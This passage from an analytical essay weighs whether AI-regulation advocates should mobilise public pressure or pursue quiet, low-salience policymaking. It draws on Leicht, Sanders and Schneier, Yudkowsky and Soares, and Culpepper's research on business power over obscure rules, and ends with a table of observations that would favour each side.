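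Leicht says seeking attention raises volatility, making both very good and very bad results more likely. He accepts that people who think disaster is nearly certain will want to take that gamble. People who think a sensible compromise is within reach have more to lose. The two sides can therefore agree about how politics works but disagree about whether to seek attention, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

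### The case for public pressure

Sanders and Schneier argue that the best-funded interests decide policy whenever the majority is unorganised. In a May 2025 survey, more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. Trump still issued his December order against state AI laws, and told officials to sue states and withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier conclude that "political solutions start with organizing", and want activists to campaign on jobs, monopoly power and the industry's influence on government as well as data centres.

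Leicht calls this a rational response to an industry that refuses to compromise. He warns companies that a few more months without rules could lead to much harsher rules later, once their opponents have turned to populists for help. But he rejects the comparison with small charities fighting the tobacco industry, because supporters of AI rules have their own money and good connections in Washington.

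Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action supports his point about money but creates a problem for his plan. If much of the money for stricter rules comes from Anthropic, a quiet negotiation between the two sides would largely be between AI companies. Residents' groups and workers, who have little money, would depend on someone else to raise their concerns.

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason for seeking attention. In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, they collect warnings from American politicians of both parties and argue that the main obstacle is getting people to understand the danger. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), they write that policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have AI under control, while people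 in the industry say regulation will solve the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the risk of human extinction "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk rose. As of August 2025, they saw nothing like a serious response from any government.

Governments have done much more since then. American officials now examine powerful models before release, and the UN Security Council has met to discuss AI. But the most unusual American measures are about hacking, so Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that officials still don't understand the danger the two of them are warning about.

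Their diagnosis doesn't necessarily favour a mass movement. If officials fail to act because they don't understand the danger, private briefings might work as well as rallies, and Leicht could support briefings. Public pressure becomes essential if officials do understand but have stronger reasons to do nothing, such as fear of losing to China or of opposition from a super PAC.

### What happens on issues nobody watches

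Both sides can cite Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. Culpepper studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands made rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. Takeovers can cost thousands of people their jobs, but voters seldom follow the rules that govern them. Political parties mostly stayed out of the issue, and the managers of large companies generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power.

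Managers owed this success more to their lobbyists and expertise than to campaign donations. Culpepper contrasted takeovers with executive pay, which makes voters angry. Expertise mattered less on pay, and politicians were more willing to act against managers' wishes.

Culpepper's findings support the advocates of mobilisation, because he found companies strongest on the kind of detailed rules that Leicht wants to keep out of public debate. Officials depend on AI companies for knowledge even more than they depended on the managers Culpepper studied, since only the companies know what their unreleased models can do. Limits on campaign spending would not remove that advantage.

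But Culpepper's findings about who wins on quiet issues don't show that loud ones produce good rules. American anger about executive pay led to the kind of near miss that Leicht fears. A 1993 law stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million of a top executive's annual pay from their taxes, unless the pay depended on performance. Many companies responded by granting more stock options, which counted as performance pay, and total pay kept rising.

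AI also differs from takeovers in ways that favour him. In Culpepper's cases, the managers within each country mostly wanted the same thing, and few of their opponents knew as much as they did. AI companies disagree about regulation, and some of the industry's critics helped build its models. Legislators who hear from experts on both sides have less reason to defer to either. But the early state laws suggest a limit, because the ones both parties agreed on most easily required little of companies.

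### The democratic objection

Leicht's plan would delay the public's say on a technology that may affect everyone. He admits that this troubles him, but argues that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge the results afterwards. He describes the delay as "buying some time to clean up our room", and would give policymakers until at least the 2028 presidential election to produce something. The public would get its say either way.

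This is a good defence of low attention, which is different from secrecy. The Obernolte and Trahan draft is obscure, but anyone can read it, reporters can ask about it, and members of Congress would have to vote on it in public. Voters aren't allowed to see the government's classified rules for testing models, so they can't judge them.

The defence is weaker for the spending Leicht suggests. Representatives who choose to work quietly use their own judgement, but if companies and advocacy groups pay to keep them off the subject, donors decide what voters hear about. Judging the results afterwards also works only if voters can undo a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody could undo the loss of control over a superintelligence, and on that view an election in 2028 may come too late.

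The practical objection is that nobody may be able to keep AI from becoming a major political issue. Leicht himself writes that "you can't fight salience", only delay or hasten it. Residents made data centres a national issue without consulting specialists on either side. His advice therefore applies mostly to subjects that are still obscure, such as how an auditor should test a model.

### Observations that would favour each side

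Neither approach has produced a federal safety law, so the evidence for both is incomplete. Some events that may happen in the next few years would help decide between them.

| Observation | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|
| Congress passes strong audit rules that few voters have heard of | Leicht |
| Companies weaken a little-known bill in committee, and hardly anyone objects | Advocates of mobilisation |
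| Support for AI rules follows electricity prices or unemployment more closely than incidents involving AI | Leicht |
| Legislators whose districts have organised campaigns vote for stricter rules than similar legislators elsewhere | Advocates of mobilisation |
| Bills written after a surge of attention leave out testing and audits | Leicht |
| Officials change their positions after private briefings on loss of control | Yudkowsky and Soares on the obstacle, Leicht on the method |
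| Officials say they understand the danger and still do nothing | Advocates of mobilisation |

Researchers could start on the second of these now by comparing successive drafts of AI bills with lobbying records. If congressional committees obtain the testing rules in 2027, those will offer another check. Officials wrote the rules with almost no public attention, and the companies they apply to knew far more about the models than anyone else did. If the rules are strict and apply equally to every company, quiet policymaking will look better than Culpepper's work suggests.
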